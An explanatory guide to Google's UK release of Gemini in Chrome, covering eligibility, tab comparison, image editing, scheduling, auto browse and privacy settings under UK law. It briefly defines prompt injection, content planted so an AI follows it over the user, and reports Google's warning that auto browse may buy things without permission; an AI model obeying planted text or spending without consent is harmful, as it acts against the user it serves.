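# Gemini in Chrome for UK desktop users

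## What did Google launch in the UK on 14 July 2026?

Google began releasing Gemini in Chrome to desktop users in the UK on 14 July 2026, about ten months after its general release on desktop in the US. Gemini in Chrome is an AI assistant built into Google's Chrome web browser. Google uses the name Gemini for both a family of AI models and the assistant that runs on them, which answers questions and writes text. The version in Chrome can also use the content of the web pages a person has open.

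People in the UK could already use Gemini on its website, but a chatbot on a website has no access to the user's other tabs. Someone who wants help with a long tenancy agreement has to paste in the text or upload the file, then do the same for the next document. In Chrome, they can open Gemini next to the agreement and ask how long the notice period is. According to Google's help page *Use Gemini in Chrome*, Chrome shares the current tab with Gemini by default, and on a computer the user can add up to ten other recent tabs. Gemini may use the content and address of each shared tab in its answer.

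### The announcement

Google announced the launch in *We're expanding Gemini in Chrome to users in the U.K* (Dsilva, 2026), a short post by Charmaine Dsilva, a senior director of product management. Dsilva wrote that "many of Chrome's latest AI features" would start reaching desktop users that day and would expand to iOS, the iPhone's operating system, the following month. Dsilva did not say that every feature was included, and did not name auto browse, a separate function in which Gemini clicks and types its way through websites to complete a task.

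Dsilva said the assistant can summarise long pages and compare information across several tabs. It also works with other Google services, so a user can schedule a meeting in Calendar, check a place in Maps, draft an email in Gmail or ask about a YouTube video without leaving the page. It can draw on earlier conversations to tailor its answers. It can also edit images found on the web from a written request, using Google's image model Nano Banana 2.

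Dsilva wrote that Google trains its models to recognise known threats such as prompt injection, in which someone places text or other content where an AI will read it, so that the AI follows it instead of the user. The assistant should also ask for confirmation before it completes a sensitive action. The post gives no test results to support Google's claims.

In this post, Dsilva mentioned only drafting emails with Gmail, whereas Google's post for an earlier launch, *We're expanding Gemini in Chrome to users in Asia Pacific*, said users could "draft and send emails". It's unclear whether the product differs or Google just edited the text. T3's *UK users just got Google Gemini in Chrome* said British readers could compose an email by voice, review it and send it without opening Gmail. That suggests only the text changed, although T3 may have been working from Google's general description of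 the assistant.

### What a UK user saw

Google added a button labelled "Ask Gemini", with a sparkle icon, to the top right corner of the browser window. Not everyone got it on the first day. Engadget wrote in *Google brings Gemini in Chrome to UK users* that it would arrive "soon", and Google says on its help page that it is releasing the assistant gradually, so some people in supported countries may still have to wait.

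Google added the button without asking users, but they have to opt in before they can use the assistant. They do this the first time they click the button, by following on-screen instructions that include a notice that Google uses the content and address of shared tabs. After that, the button opens a side panel where the user can chat with Gemini while the web page stays visible beside it. A glowing underline appears on any tab whose content Gemini is using.

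The panel sits on the right by default. Android Authority's *Gemini in Chrome is expanding to even more desktop users* (2026), written by someone who had tried the assistant, explains how to move it to the left using the "Side panel position" option under Appearance in Chrome's settings. A pop-out button at the top of the panel turns it into a floating window, and another control docks it back to its original tab. From the panel, users can also start a new chat, find recent ones, switch between Gemini models, or choose Live, a mode for spoken conversation. Opting in also adds Gemini to the menu bar on a Mac or the system tray on Windows, with keyboard shortcuts to open it.

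MacRumors' *Google Chrome's Gemini AI Features Roll Out to UK Users* (2026) explained that users who don't want the Gemini button can remove it by right-clicking "Ask Gemini" and choosing "Unpin". Android Central's *Gemini is officially rolling out to Google Chrome users in the UK* said that keeping an AI inside the browser made more sense than jumping between tabs and chatbots, but that Google still had to show this was more than "a flashy AI demo".

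### Who can use it

Google's requirements for using Gemini in Chrome on a desktop do not include a paid subscription. In June, a month before the UK launch, Google said users needed a Mac, a Windows computer or a Chromebook Plus (a higher-specification laptop that runs Google's own operating system). It did not list Linux computers. Users also had to be signed in to the latest version of Chrome, on a device set to a supported language in a supported region. The sign-in requirement excludes people who use Chrome without a Google account, and it means nobody can use Gemini in Incognito mode, Chrome's private browsing window.

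Google added the UK to its list of regions between June and August, along with Jersey, Guernsey, the Isle of Man, Gibraltar, Bermuda, the Falkland Islands and most of the other British overseas territories. Google seems to have treated the UK and its dependencies largely as a single block, although Pitcairn was already on the list. No European Union member state appears on either month's list, so users in Belfast qualify but those in Dublin don't. If eligible users can't find the button, Google advises restarting the browser and turning off any VPN, which can make a computer appear to be in another country. It adds that the recorded location may be out of date for someone who has recently travelled.

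Gemini in Chrome supports English and about fifty other languages, including Polish, Romanian, Bengali and Gujarati, but not Welsh, Punjabi or Urdu. The device itself must be set to a supported language, so someone whose computer is in Welsh would apparently have to change that setting to get the assistant.

An organisation's administrator controls access for work and school accounts. According to Google's help page for users, the administrator must enable access, which suggests that it is off by default. But Google (2026) told administrators in a June notice about Workspace, its suite of services for organisations, that the assistant is on by default unless they have already disabled either the Gemini app or the Gemini setting in Chrome. The two statements are compatible if leaving the default alone counts as enabling access. In that case, an employee of a British firm whose administrator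 has never changed these settings probably has the button, but the notice predates the UK launch, so I would not rely on it too much for any particular employer.

The minimum age for UK users is less clear. In June, users had to be 18 or over, and Google offered age verification to adults who needed to prove their age. By August, Google had rewritten the page to say that parents who supervise a child of 13 or older could turn off the child's access to Gemini in Chrome with Family Link, its parental-control service. The page also listed several things that users under 18 could not do, so Google must have opened the assistant to teenagers in at least some places. But the list of regions that includes the UK has the heading "For users 18 or older", and Google's *Use Gemini in Chrome* kept that heading in October. Dsilva's post does not mention age.

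Teenagers probably qualify in some countries, but not yet in the UK. This is an inference from a heading, and it would be wrong if the UK is on a separate list of countries that Google may keep for under-18s. Google clearly documents UK access only for adults. A British 15-year-old who finds a working "Ask Gemini" button would probably get a reduced version, without Live, the microphone or auto browse.

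A user who doesn't find Gemini in Chrome can still use the separate Gemini app. Google requires a parent to enable access to the app through Family Link for a child under 13, "or the applicable age in your country". Teenagers above that age can have much of the same conversation in the app, but without the side panel and the open page beside it.

### iPhones, Android and the address bar

Google promised the iOS version for August, but there seems to be no announcement or press report confirming that it reached UK iPhones then or later in the autumn. It may have been released quietly, since Google tends to switch such features on in stages. MacRumors' *Google Rolls Out Gemini AI for Chrome on iPhone and iPad* (2025) reported that when the US version came out in December 2025, a Gemini icon replaced the Google Lens logo at the left of the address bar for users who had version 143 of Chrome,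 were signed in, had the browser set to English and were not in Incognito mode. UK users could look for the same icon to check whether they have the feature. Google had announced the desktop and iOS versions together in Asia-Pacific, so staggering them in the UK was a choice, not standard practice for these launches.

Dsilva did not promise an Android version in the post. Sood (2026), in *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades*, reported that the Android version first appeared in the US on 18 August, with page summaries, questions about the open page, links to Google apps and image tools. In early October, Sudhanshu K (2026), in *Google is preparing to expand Gemini in Chrome on Android*, reported that the Gemini button had appeared on some devices in Canary, the edition of Chrome that Google uses to test changes, and took this as a sign that more regions would follow.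 The Android version reached India within days, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Gemini In Google Chrome Now Live On Android In India*. None of these reports mentions a UK release on Android, so only the desktop version's UK release is well established.

UK desktop users got a second AI feature that summer. On 26 August, Cubbins (2026) reported in *AI Mode hits Chrome address bars in the UK* that Google had brought AI Mode to the browser's address bar there, letting users add open tabs as context, upload images and ask follow-up questions. AI Mode is a form of Google Search that divides a question into subtopics, searches the web for all of them at once and writes an answer with links. Gemini in Chrome is an assistant that starts from the page the user has open and can also work in services such as Calendar and Gmail.

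Gemini in Chrome and AI Mode overlap a good deal, and users could easily mistake one for the other. The AI Mode button in the address bar used to do little more than pass on what the user had typed. In February 2026 Google added a "plus" menu with options for recent tabs, images, files, image creation with Nano Banana and a choice of models, according to 9to5Google's *Google brings full AI Mode prompt box to Chrome address bar* (2026). 9to5Google noted that tab sharing works just as it does in Gemini in Chrome. Google also makes a similar case for both products. Its *A new way to explore the web with AI Mode in Chrome* reported that early testers liked not having to switch tabs constantly to get help with a long article or video.

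AI Mode also has a side panel, which opens when the user asks about the current page from the address bar, according to Google's *Use AI Mode in Chrome*. A UK user may now find two Google panels that can answer questions about the same web page. AI Mode questions go into the account's search history, while Gemini chats appear under Gemini's own menu. Unpinning "Ask Gemini" doesn't remove AI Mode from the address bar. To do that, the user has to right-click the bar and untick "Always show AI Mode".

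## How does it compare tabs, edit images and schedule meetings?

The user starts all three tasks from the same text box in the side panel. Gemini compares tabs using the content of the pages the user shares. It edits images with a separate image model, Nano Banana 2. To schedule a meeting, it needs access to the user's Google Calendar.

### Comparing tabs

The user can add up to ten tabs to the current one, from any open Chrome window, so Gemini can compare eleven in all. To add them, the user clicks "Add tabs" in the text box and chooses from their recent tabs, or types @ and searches for one. A tick appears beside each added tab, and "Show shared tabs", above the text box, opens a list where the user can remove any of them. Every new chat begins with the current tab, even if it's irrelevant to the comparison, so it's worth checking the list before asking a question.

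Google says on its help page that Gemini uses the content of shared pages to respond, but doesn't describe how. Generally, the software behind a language model combines the text of the pages and the user's question into one long input, and the model writes its answer piece by piece from that. Unless Google has added a separate tool for the job, no price-comparison program looks up each laptop and fills in the table. The model writes "£649" in a table because that figure appeared near a product's name in the text. This usually works, but it also explains the typical mistake of putting a correct figure beside the wrong product or the wrong version of the right one.

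The answer also depends on how much of each page reaches the model. Shops often put specifications in a section that opens only when clicked, and Google's help page doesn't cover whether Gemini reads text that is still hidden, so opening those sections first is a sensible precaution. If the user shares a Google Doc, however, Gemini may fetch the entire document from their account, including parts that the tab hasn't loaded.

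Google mostly presents tab comparison as a shopping aid. *A smarter, more helpful AI powered Chrome arrives in Australia* (Dsilva, 2026) gives the example of a table comparing vegan protein powders from several sites. Google's *The new era of browsing*, which introduced the side panel in January 2026, reports that testers had used it to compare options across many tabs and to summarise product reviews from different shops. Google's short November guide, *Get quick answers from Gemini on any website* (2026), also suggests comparing products. *Google steers Chrome users to Gemini for product details and reviews* (Rijo, 2026) describes the guide's picture, which shows a sleeping bag on sale beside a request to summarise its reviews. Rijo thought the shop page was a mock-up.

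Suppose someone has three laptop pages open. The laptops and prices here are invented, but the pages are typical of what shops publish.

- The Alder 14 costs £649. It has 16 GB of memory and 512 GB of storage, weighs 1.3 kg and has a battery life of "up to 15 hours".
- The Birch 13 has "from £599" at the top of the page and "up to 16 GB memory, up to 512 GB storage" further down. The £599 version has only 8 GB and 256 GB, and choosing the larger amounts raises the price to £729. It weighs 1.2 kg and the battery lasts "up to 18 hours".
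- The Cedar 15 is "£699 after cashback". The buyer pays £799 and claims £100 back from the manufacturer. It has 16 GB of memory and 1 TB of storage, and weighs 1.7 kg. The page gives the battery's capacity, 70 watt-hours, but not how long it lasts.

The user opens Gemini on the first page, adds the other two tabs and types: "Compare these laptops in a table. I need 16 GB of memory. Give the price I'd pay today for that version, plus storage, weight and battery life. If a page doesn't give something, write 'not stated'." The assistant should return something like this:

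| Laptop | Price today with 16 GB | Storage | Weight | Battery life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder 14 | £649 | 512 GB | 1.3 kg | Up to 15 hours |
| Birch 13 | £729 | 512 GB | 1.2 kg | Up to 18 hours |
| Cedar 15 | £799 (£699 after cashback) | 1 TB | 1.7 kg | Not stated |

The user should check the prices first. Gemini could wrongly pair the Birch's £599 price with 16 GB of memory, since the page contains both figures. The Birch would then look £50 cheaper than the Alder, when the 16 GB version this buyer needs costs £729, which is £80 more than the Alder. If the shop's page loads the £729 price only after the visitor selects the larger version, the text Gemini receives may not include it. In that case, the best answer is that the page doesn't give the price.

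The battery figures, "up to 15 hours" and "up to 18 hours", are the manufacturers' own and may come from different tests, so they may not be directly comparable. For the Cedar, "not stated" is more useful than a figure the model has estimated from the battery's capacity, because the user couldn't tell an estimate from a published figure in the same column. The table also leaves out anything the user didn't ask about, such as whether a laptop is refurbished, how long the warranty lasts and what delivery costs.

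A quick way to check a cell is to go back to the tab and search the page for the number with Ctrl+F, or Command+F on a Mac. Asking Gemini to quote the sentence it used can help find the right place, but the quotation also comes from the model, so it doesn't replace looking at the page. The section on accuracy covers how often such answers are wrong.

A person could make this table for three laptops by hand in a few minutes. The assistant saves more time with eleven tabs, but the four-column table then has 44 cells to check instead of 12. A reasonable compromise is to use the larger table to rule out most of the options, then check every figure for the two or three that remain.

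Dsilva's Australian post also described a related function that recalls pages the user visited earlier, so they can close tabs they were saving for later. Dsilva didn't mention it in the UK announcement, possibly for brevity.

### Editing images

To change a picture on a web page, the user opens the side panel and describes the result they want. They don't have to save or upload the picture. Google's product page, *Help right where you need it*, gives the example of asking Gemini to add light contemporary furniture to an empty-looking living room.

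Nano Banana 2 generates a new picture from the existing one and the written request. In ordinary photo editing, a person can add a sofa and leave the rest of the photograph unchanged, but an image model may also alter things the user wanted to keep, such as the position of a window or the pattern on a rug. Naming those things in the request ("keep the walls, window and floor as they are") helps, as does comparing the two pictures afterwards.

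Google says that Gemini transforms images "in your current browser window", which doesn't make clear where the result appears. The most likely place is the side panel, where the user types the request and Gemini answers. The edit doesn't change the website itself, so other visitors still see the original image.

Google also suggests using the image model to turn research data, or a whole web page, into an infographic. An infographic needs more checking than the living room picture, where a sofa of the wrong shade does little harm, because it can look professional even with a wrong percentage or a bar of the wrong length. The living room picture also needs checking if the user plans to buy furniture, because the model doesn't have the room's measurements. A table that fits in the picture may be too big for the real room, and may not match any table on sale.

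In January, Google said image editing was available to everyone with Gemini in Chrome, so it didn't require a subscription. A UK user who makes many edits may well reach a limit, because AI companies commonly restrict image generation, which uses a lot of computing power. Neither of Dsilva's two posts mentions a daily allowance.

The two posts don't mention watermarks either. When Google brought Nano Banana to the separate Gemini app in 2025, it said that images would carry a visible mark and SynthID, an invisible watermark that software can detect. Google probably kept the invisible one in Chrome, but its posts about Chrome don't confirm this. Anyone who publishes an edited picture should say that AI changed it rather than rely on a watermark to tell people.

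For now, users have to explain in words which part of a picture they mean. Google's product page lists a point-and-ask function as "coming soon". In its example, the user uses the cursor to select two of the three dogs in a photograph and asks for party hats. The function would also let users select a paragraph or a product and ask about that alone.

### Scheduling a meeting

Gemini can add events to a calendar only through Connected Apps, the Google services that a user lets it take information from or act in. Google's January list included Gmail, Calendar, YouTube, Maps, Google Shopping and Google Flights. Users can enable them in Gemini's settings, under Connected Apps.

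Suppose a UK user is looking at the page for an American university's webinar and types "add this to my calendar". Gemini has to find the title, date, start time, length and joining link, and put each in the right field of a Calendar entry. According to Dsilva's Australian post, Gemini has safeguards to ask for confirmation before it adds an event. Once the user agrees, the entry should appear in their calendar.

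The start time is the detail most likely to be wrong. If the webinar begins at 15:00 in New York in July, the correct entry is 20:00, because the UK is five hours ahead.

An entry at 15:00 means that Gemini copied the time without converting it, and the user will turn up five hours early. An entry at 19:00 is right in UTC but has not been adjusted for British Summer Time. The most awkward mistake is 21:00, because it can come from a correct calculation. Many American websites write "EST" (Eastern Standard Time) all year, although New York uses it only in winter. Someone who takes the abbreviation literally will get 21:00 and miss the first hour.

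UK time is five hours ahead of New York for most of the year, but only four hours ahead for two or three weeks in March and about a week in autumn, because the US and the UK change their clocks on different dates. A date such as "7/9" on the page can also cause trouble, because an American reader will understand it as 9 July, while a British reader will probably understand it as 7 September.

Gemini may handle all of this correctly. Language models are trained on plenty of text about time zones, and "3 pm ET" on an event page is a strong clue. A page that gives only "3 pm" is harder, because the model has to guess the time zone from details such as the organiser's address. Dsilva's posts describe scheduling but don't discuss time zones. Users can reduce the risk of a mistake by including the time zone in the request, for example "This is New York time. Add it in UK time and tell me both."

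The confirmation step helps only if the user compares the entry with the page, and it's easy to approve an entry that looks right without checking. If the event page has its own "Add to calendar" link, that may be safer, since the linked file normally includes the time zone. Mistakes matter more for meetings with other people, because everyone invited may get the wrong time.

Google also describes requests that use several services in a row. In its example of a trip to a conference, Gemini finds an old email with the event details, uses Google Flights to suggest flights, and later drafts an email telling colleagues when the traveller will arrive. This is more convenient than doing each step separately, but an error in the first step carries through to the others. If Gemini picks the email about last year's conference, it may recommend flights for the wrong week.

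### Gmail, Maps, YouTube and saved prompts

Email works much the same way. The user asks for an email in the side panel, edits the draft if necessary and, in the Australian version, sends it with one click. Someone comparing laptops could ask Gemini to send the table to a colleague without opening Gmail. The recipient's address is worth checking as carefully as the text, particularly if the user knows two people with the same first name.

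Someone reading a restaurant review could use Maps to check where the restaurant is. Google's product page gives the example of asking for a YouTube video's top five takeaways, and its help page suggests looking up past photos and albums.

People who often make the same request can save it as a "Skill" and reuse it on another page with one click. Google's example is a request for substitutes that would make a recipe vegan. Shopping examples include summarising reviews, getting help with sizes and checking a shop's returns policy. A Skill only saves typing, so its answers need the same checks as Gemini's other answers. Dsilva didn't mention Skills in the UK announcement, and Google doesn't say on the product page which countries have them.

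### Which Gemini models have run the assistant?

Google said in January 2026 that it had built the new version of Gemini in Chrome on Gemini 3, then its most capable model. By March it was using Gemini 3.1 for the release in three more countries, according to The Tech Outlook's *Gemini in Chrome expands to India, New Zealand and Canada*. In April, Dsilva reported the same version for Australia.

Dsilva didn't name a model in the UK announcement in July. UK users probably got Gemini 3.1 or newer, as it would be odd for Google to launch in the UK with an older model than it had used in Australia three months earlier. PPC Land linked the side panel to Gemini 3 in *Chrome auto browse lets AI agents book travel and fill forms alone*, published on the day of the UK launch, but it took this from Google's January post, which it mistook for a new one.

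It is unclear which model version Gemini in Chrome currently uses. Rijo noted that the model menu in Google's November picture read "Flash", Google's name for its faster and cheaper models. The label has no version number, so Google can replace the model behind it without changing what users see. Users can also choose another model from the menu, so two people who ask the same question about the same page may get answers from different models. Recording the date and the name in the menu makes it easier to report an error or repeat a test.

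### Auto browse

In everything described so far, the user finds the pages and Gemini works with their content or acts in a Google service. With auto browse, Gemini operates the websites itself. In the laptop example, Gemini in Chrome can compare three pages that the user has found, while auto browse could search for laptops, choose which shops to visit and put a laptop in the basket. In the webinar example, auto browse could also fill in the registration form.

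Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* sets out the procedure. The user describes a task, checks the plan Gemini proposes and clicks "Start Task". An icon marks the tab Gemini is working in, and a notification appears at the top of the browser when Gemini needs the user to do something. The user can take over at any time, hand the task back or stop it. With permission, Gemini can also sign in to websites using Google Password Manager, which doesn't reveal the user's stored passwords to Gemini. Google designed auto browse to hand over to the user for certain steps, including final payment, but warns that it may buy something without permission. The section on prompt injection covers these risks.

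Google's suggested prompts for auto browse include finding supplies on the craft marketplace Etsy to recreate a photo booth and adding them to the basket, without spending more than $75 (9to5Google, 2026). They also include registering a team using the names and positions in a roster. *Chrome's auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* (McNeal, 2026) reports that Jacob Bank, a Google vice-president, used it to complete a school lottery form of more than ten pages for his daughter. Auto browse is probably more useful for long, dull forms than for shopping, because the user already knows the right answers to a form and can check them before submitting.

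Google launched auto browse on 28 January 2026 for US subscribers to two of its paid plans, AI Pro and AI Ultra. PPC Land wrongly reported that Google had introduced it on 14 July, the day of the UK launch, and repeated the error at the end of that month. PPC Land had taken an older post to be new. Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026), published on 28 January, quotes a remark about testers scheduling appointments and filling out forms that also appears in that post.

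Rijo's November article for PPC Land could also mislead British readers. Rijo wrote that on 14 July Google "gave UK desktop users access and added auto browse", which sounds as if the UK received both. But in the next sentence Rijo said that only US subscribers had auto browse at launch, and Dsilva had left it out of the UK announcement.

Since then, Google has extended auto browse slowly:

| Date in 2026 | Who got auto browse |
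|---|---|
| 28 January | AI Pro and Ultra subscribers in the US, on desktop |
| May | Users of Chrome on Android |
| October | AI Pro and Ultra subscribers in India, on desktop |
| 3 December | AI Plus subscribers in the US and India |

Cubbins (2026) reported the Indian desktop release in *Google expands Gemini in Chrome to Android in India*, and Kanchwala noted that it was only for the two more expensive plans. McNeal gave the date for Android and reported the December change. McNeal also wrote that Google sells AI Plus in more than 160 countries and territories, but that it was unclear whether subscribers outside the US and India would get auto browse.

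UK users almost certainly don't have auto browse as of early December 2026. Google's product page listed only India and the United States in November, and Bank named the same two countries on 3 December. This is an inference, because Google hasn't said outright that the UK is excluded. Google also releases features gradually, so a few UK users could have auto browse without an announcement. The general help page for Gemini in Chrome is confusing because it suggests asking the assistant to "complete multi-step actions on your behalf" and describes a setting called "Let Gemini browse for you", but doesn't list beside either the countries that have the function.

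Gemini Spark, a Google agent that carries out tasks in the background, doesn't offer UK users a way round this. Coimbra and Dsilva (2026), in *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome*, announced on 30 July that Spark could use auto browse, starting in the US. Spark's UK exclusion is explicit. PPC Land's *Gemini Spark blocks EU and UK users as Google adds 160 countries* cited Google's support pages, which listed the UK among the places where Spark was unavailable.

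Where auto browse was available in August 2026, Google let AI Pro subscribers request up to 20 tasks a day and AI Ultra subscribers up to 200, and it also limited how many tasks could run at the same time. Google published these limits before it opened auto browse to the cheaper AI Plus plan, so they don't include an allowance for that plan. The limits don't apply to tab comparisons or other ordinary questions. Someone in the UK who buys AI Pro for the 20 daily tasks probably wouldn't be able to use any of them.

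## What information does Google receive, and what can users switch off?

Suppose a tenant has a tenancy agreement open on a letting agent's website and asks Gemini in Chrome how long the notice period is. Google receives the question, the page's content and its web address, even though one clause contains the answer. The page probably also gives the tenant's and landlord's names and the rent, and perhaps the landlord's bank details.

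The text has to leave the computer because the Gemini model runs on Google's servers. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and the accompanying questions and answers warn that some of the page content Gemini uses might not be visible to the user. So Gemini can receive text from a collapsed section of a page, although Google doesn't promise that it always will. The page's address can also reveal search terms or a customer reference, because some websites include them in it.

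Google also collects technical details, such as device identifiers, browser type and operating system. It collects Gemini's answer and information about the steps the model took to produce it. If the tenant asks Gemini to find a page they visited last week, Google collects the relevant addresses from their Chrome history.

Gemini should receive none of this before the tenant opens it. According to Google's *Meet Gemini in Chrome*, the assistant activates only when the user clicks its icon or presses a keyboard shortcut. (Chrome can send Google browsing data in other ways, such as history sync, with or without Gemini.) It's less clear whether the page's text leaves the computer when the panel opens or only with the first question, so if a sensitive page is open, it's safer to assume that opening the panel sends its text.

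### Which tabs can Gemini use?

UK users see a short notice the first time they open the assistant. In the wording Engadget quoted, "Google uses the content and URL of shared tabs" and "Your current tab is shared in new chats". Users can change the setting at any time, according to the notice. The quoted wording doesn't mention how long Google keeps anything, or that people may review some chats.

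Users can check what they are sharing by looking for the glowing underline or opening the "Show shared tabs" list. Removing a tab from the list affects only the current chat. To stop new chats from automatically sharing the open page, users have to turn off "Share current tab by default" in Chrome's settings. They can then add a tab by hand when a question needs one.

When a user shares a Google Doc tab, Gemini may fetch the whole document, so someone who has scrolled through two pages of a 40-page file may be sharing all 40. This doesn't seem to require connecting the Workspace app, which Google describes as a way to let Gemini use more of a person's content.

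Google always collects some location data. With "Precise location" off, Gemini estimates where the user is from their IP address (the number that identifies their internet connection) and may also use the home or work address in their Google Account. Google stores only a general area with the chat, one larger than three square kilometres with at least 1,000 users. Another Google service, such as Maps, may still pass on a precise location to fulfil a request.

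### How long does Google keep it, and who can see it?

For a personal account, most of this depends on a setting called "Keep activity". When it's on, Google saves the tenant's question and Gemini's answer in a record called Gemini Apps activity, and deletes them after 18 months unless the tenant chooses another period. By default, a chat from the day of the UK launch would be deleted in January 2028.

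| What Google keeps | For how long | Can the user delete it sooner? |
|---|---|---|
| Chats with Keep activity on | 18 months by default, or 3 months, 36 months or indefinitely | Yes |
| Chats with Keep activity off, and temporary chats | 72 hours | They don't appear in the activity record |
| Content of shared pages | "Temporarily", with no period given | It doesn't appear in the activity record |
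| Chats that human reviewers have seen | Up to three years | No |

The row on page content is the least satisfactory. Google says the content won't appear in the activity record, but also says it stores information from websites there when Keep activity is on. Perhaps the record holds a page's title and address while the full text goes into a separate, temporary log, but that's a guess. Either way, whatever Gemini repeats from the page becomes part of the chat. If Gemini tells a tenant "You must give Mrs Patel two months' notice", the landlord's name stays in the tenant's activity for as long as the chat does.

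Human reviewers, including contractors, check a subset of chats for poor, inaccurate or harmful answers and suggest better ones. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to contractors, but a name or address in the chat itself may remain. Because the reviewed copy is no longer linked to the account, deleting the activity doesn't delete that copy.

With Keep activity on, Google also uses saved activity to train its AI models. Under the privacy notice, Google may use page content shared from a browser, as well as the typed question, to improve its services. Google uses transcripts from Live, the spoken mode, for training, but it uses the audio only if the user agrees.

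Turning off Keep activity stops Google from training its models on future chats and ends human review aimed at improving its services. Reviewers may still see chats for safety reasons, and Google may still use chats to create anonymised data. Gemini also can't use Workspace services such as Gmail and Calendar while the setting is off, so a user who wants it to schedule meetings has to leave the setting on and allow Google to train on their chats. I think this is the most important trade-off for someone with a personal account, and it would be easy to miss.

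Feedback is another exception. If a user with Keep activity off submits feedback on an answer, Google also collects their last 24 hours of chats, including uploads and anything from connected apps. Google may use this material to develop its AI, and it keeps staff-reviewed material for up to three years. Users who turned the setting off for privacy should probably avoid the "Good response" and "Bad response" buttons.

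Google says it doesn't use Gemini chats to show people ads, and that it will tell users clearly if this changes.

### Memory and Personal Intelligence

Gemini's use of earlier conversations, which Dsilva mentioned in the UK announcement, depends on a feature called Memory. Google had brought Memory to UK Gemini users in April, and its *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* said Memory would be on by default. If the tenant asks about notice periods in August and removal firms in September, Gemini may infer that they are moving house and tailor its answer.

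According to the privacy notice, Gemini may use sensitive information from earlier chats. Users can turn Memory off, delete those chats or use a temporary chat, which Gemini doesn't remember. Some users can also view and correct a summary of what Gemini has remembered about them.

Personal Intelligence lets Gemini draw on Gmail, Google Photos, Search and YouTube to tailor its answers, even when the user hasn't asked it to look there. Connected Apps alone lets a user ask Gemini to find a hotel booking in Gmail, for example. With Personal Intelligence, Gemini could find the booking itself when the user asks for restaurant suggestions, and recommend places near the hotel.

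As of early September, UK users couldn't get Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini use information from connected services. Google's *Personal Intelligence* described a test release for adults with personal accounts in every country except the UK, Switzerland, Nigeria and the members of the European Economic Area. Google says the feature is optional and lets users choose which services to connect. If it reaches the UK, users who want Gemini to stop using information from a service will need to disconnect the service and delete the chats that contain the information. Google says Gemini could otherwise pick it up again from those chats.

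### Work and school accounts

The rules are stricter for many work and school accounts. Google (2026) promises organisations that it won't train generative AI models on their prompts, documents or web page content, or let anyone review their content, without permission. Administrators decide whether Google saves conversations and whether it deletes them after 3, 18 or 36 months. If history is off, Google keeps new chats for up to 72 hours, as it does for personal accounts. Personal Intelligence isn't available on these work and school accounts.

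These promises apply only to what Google calls qualifying editions of Workspace. Administrators can give other staff access too, but *Gemini in Chrome*, Google's help page for administrators, says those staff use Gemini under consumer terms. Two colleagues with similar-looking work accounts could therefore have quite different protection, and would probably have to ask their IT department which terms apply.

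Besides the two settings that can block the assistant, administrators can set a general default for AI features in Chrome. Its labels are confusing. One option is "Allow feature without improving AI models", but Google says the setting doesn't affect model training, which depends on the organisation's Workspace agreement.

Google gives workplace administrators audit logs of how people use the Gemini app, so employees' use may not be private from their employer. As of October, Gemini in Chrome wasn't covered by the independent security certifications (ISO and SOC) that Google holds for Gemini in Workspace, though Google says it plans to work towards them. A British firm that requires those certificates from its suppliers may have to keep the assistant switched off for now.

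### What does each control do?

The settings are in three places. Users can remove individual tabs in the side panel. Chrome's settings, under "AI innovations" and then "Gemini in Chrome", cover default tab sharing, location, the microphone and the button. The Keep activity, Memory and Connected Apps settings belong to the user's Gemini account, so they also affect the separate Gemini app.

| Control | What it does | What it doesn't do |
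|---|---|---|
| Remove tab | Stops sharing one tab in the current chat | Stop the next chat from sharing the current tab |
| Share current tab by default (off) | Starts new chats without the current tab | Prevent the user from adding tabs |
| Precise location (off) | Limits Gemini in Chrome to an estimated location | Stop Google from collecting a general area |
| Microphone (off) | Blocks spoken requests | Affect typed chats |
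| Keep activity (off) | Keeps future chats out of training and cuts storage to 72 hours | Delete past chats, or prevent safety reviews |
| Auto-delete | Changes how long Google keeps saved chats | Remove copies that reviewers have seen |
| Memory (off) | Stops Gemini from using past chats to tailor answers | Delete those chats |
| Connected Apps (disconnect) | Ends Gemini's access to that app's private content | Remove what earlier chats already contain |
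| Unpin | Hides the "Ask Gemini" button | Change any privacy setting or delete anything |

"Unpin" hides the Gemini button but doesn't turn Gemini off, although users could easily think it does. Hiding the button makes it less likely that someone will open Gemini by accident, and Gemini receives no pages unless it is opened. But the keyboard shortcut has a separate setting and may still open the assistant. If the user has left default sharing on, a new chat will then share whatever page is open.

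A cautious user who still wants the assistant could turn off default tab sharing and precise location without losing much. Turning off Keep activity is a harder choice because it affects Gmail and Calendar, but someone who only wants summaries and comparisons would lose little by doing so.

### What does UK law require?

The UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) and the Data Protection Act 2018 are the main laws governing Google's handling of UK users' data. They apply even though an American company, Google LLC, provides Gemini in the UK. Google must have a legal basis for each use of personal data, explain what it does with the data, collect no more than it needs and keep it no longer than necessary. People can ask for a copy of their data, have mistakes corrected, request deletion and object to some uses. The Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations add rules about reading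 information from a person's device.

Google's legal basis for answering the tenant's question is its contract with the user. Its basis for using the question to improve its products and AI models is "legitimate interests", which means that it considers its reasons strong enough to proceed without consent, provided that it protects users' privacy. The tenant has a right to object to this second use, and Google would then have to stop unless it had compelling grounds to continue. For future chats, turning off Keep activity is much quicker than objecting formally.

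Google also processes data about people who aren't using Gemini, such as the landlord, and again cites legitimate interests. The landlord has the same legal rights as the tenant, but would probably never find out that there was any processing to object to.

Two of Google's practices look open to challenge. The first is saying that it keeps some data "temporarily". UK law requires a company to tell people how long it will keep their data, or at least how it decides, and "temporarily" does neither, although Google may give more detail in its general retention policy. The second is turning Memory on by default while listing consent as its legal basis. Consent under the UK GDPR requires a clear positive action, so a setting that is on by default doesn't normally qualify, but Google may ask for agreement during set-up or may have changed the default since April.

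The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, doesn't seem to have published a view on Gemini in Chrome. In January 2026 it published a report on agentic AI, systems that can carry out tasks with some independence. In *AI’ll get that!* (2026), the ICO's announcement of the report, executive director William Malcolm said "the public needs assurances their personal information is secure and well managed" before trusting such systems. He added that the ICO would monitor developments during 2026 and work with developers to make sure they understood the law.

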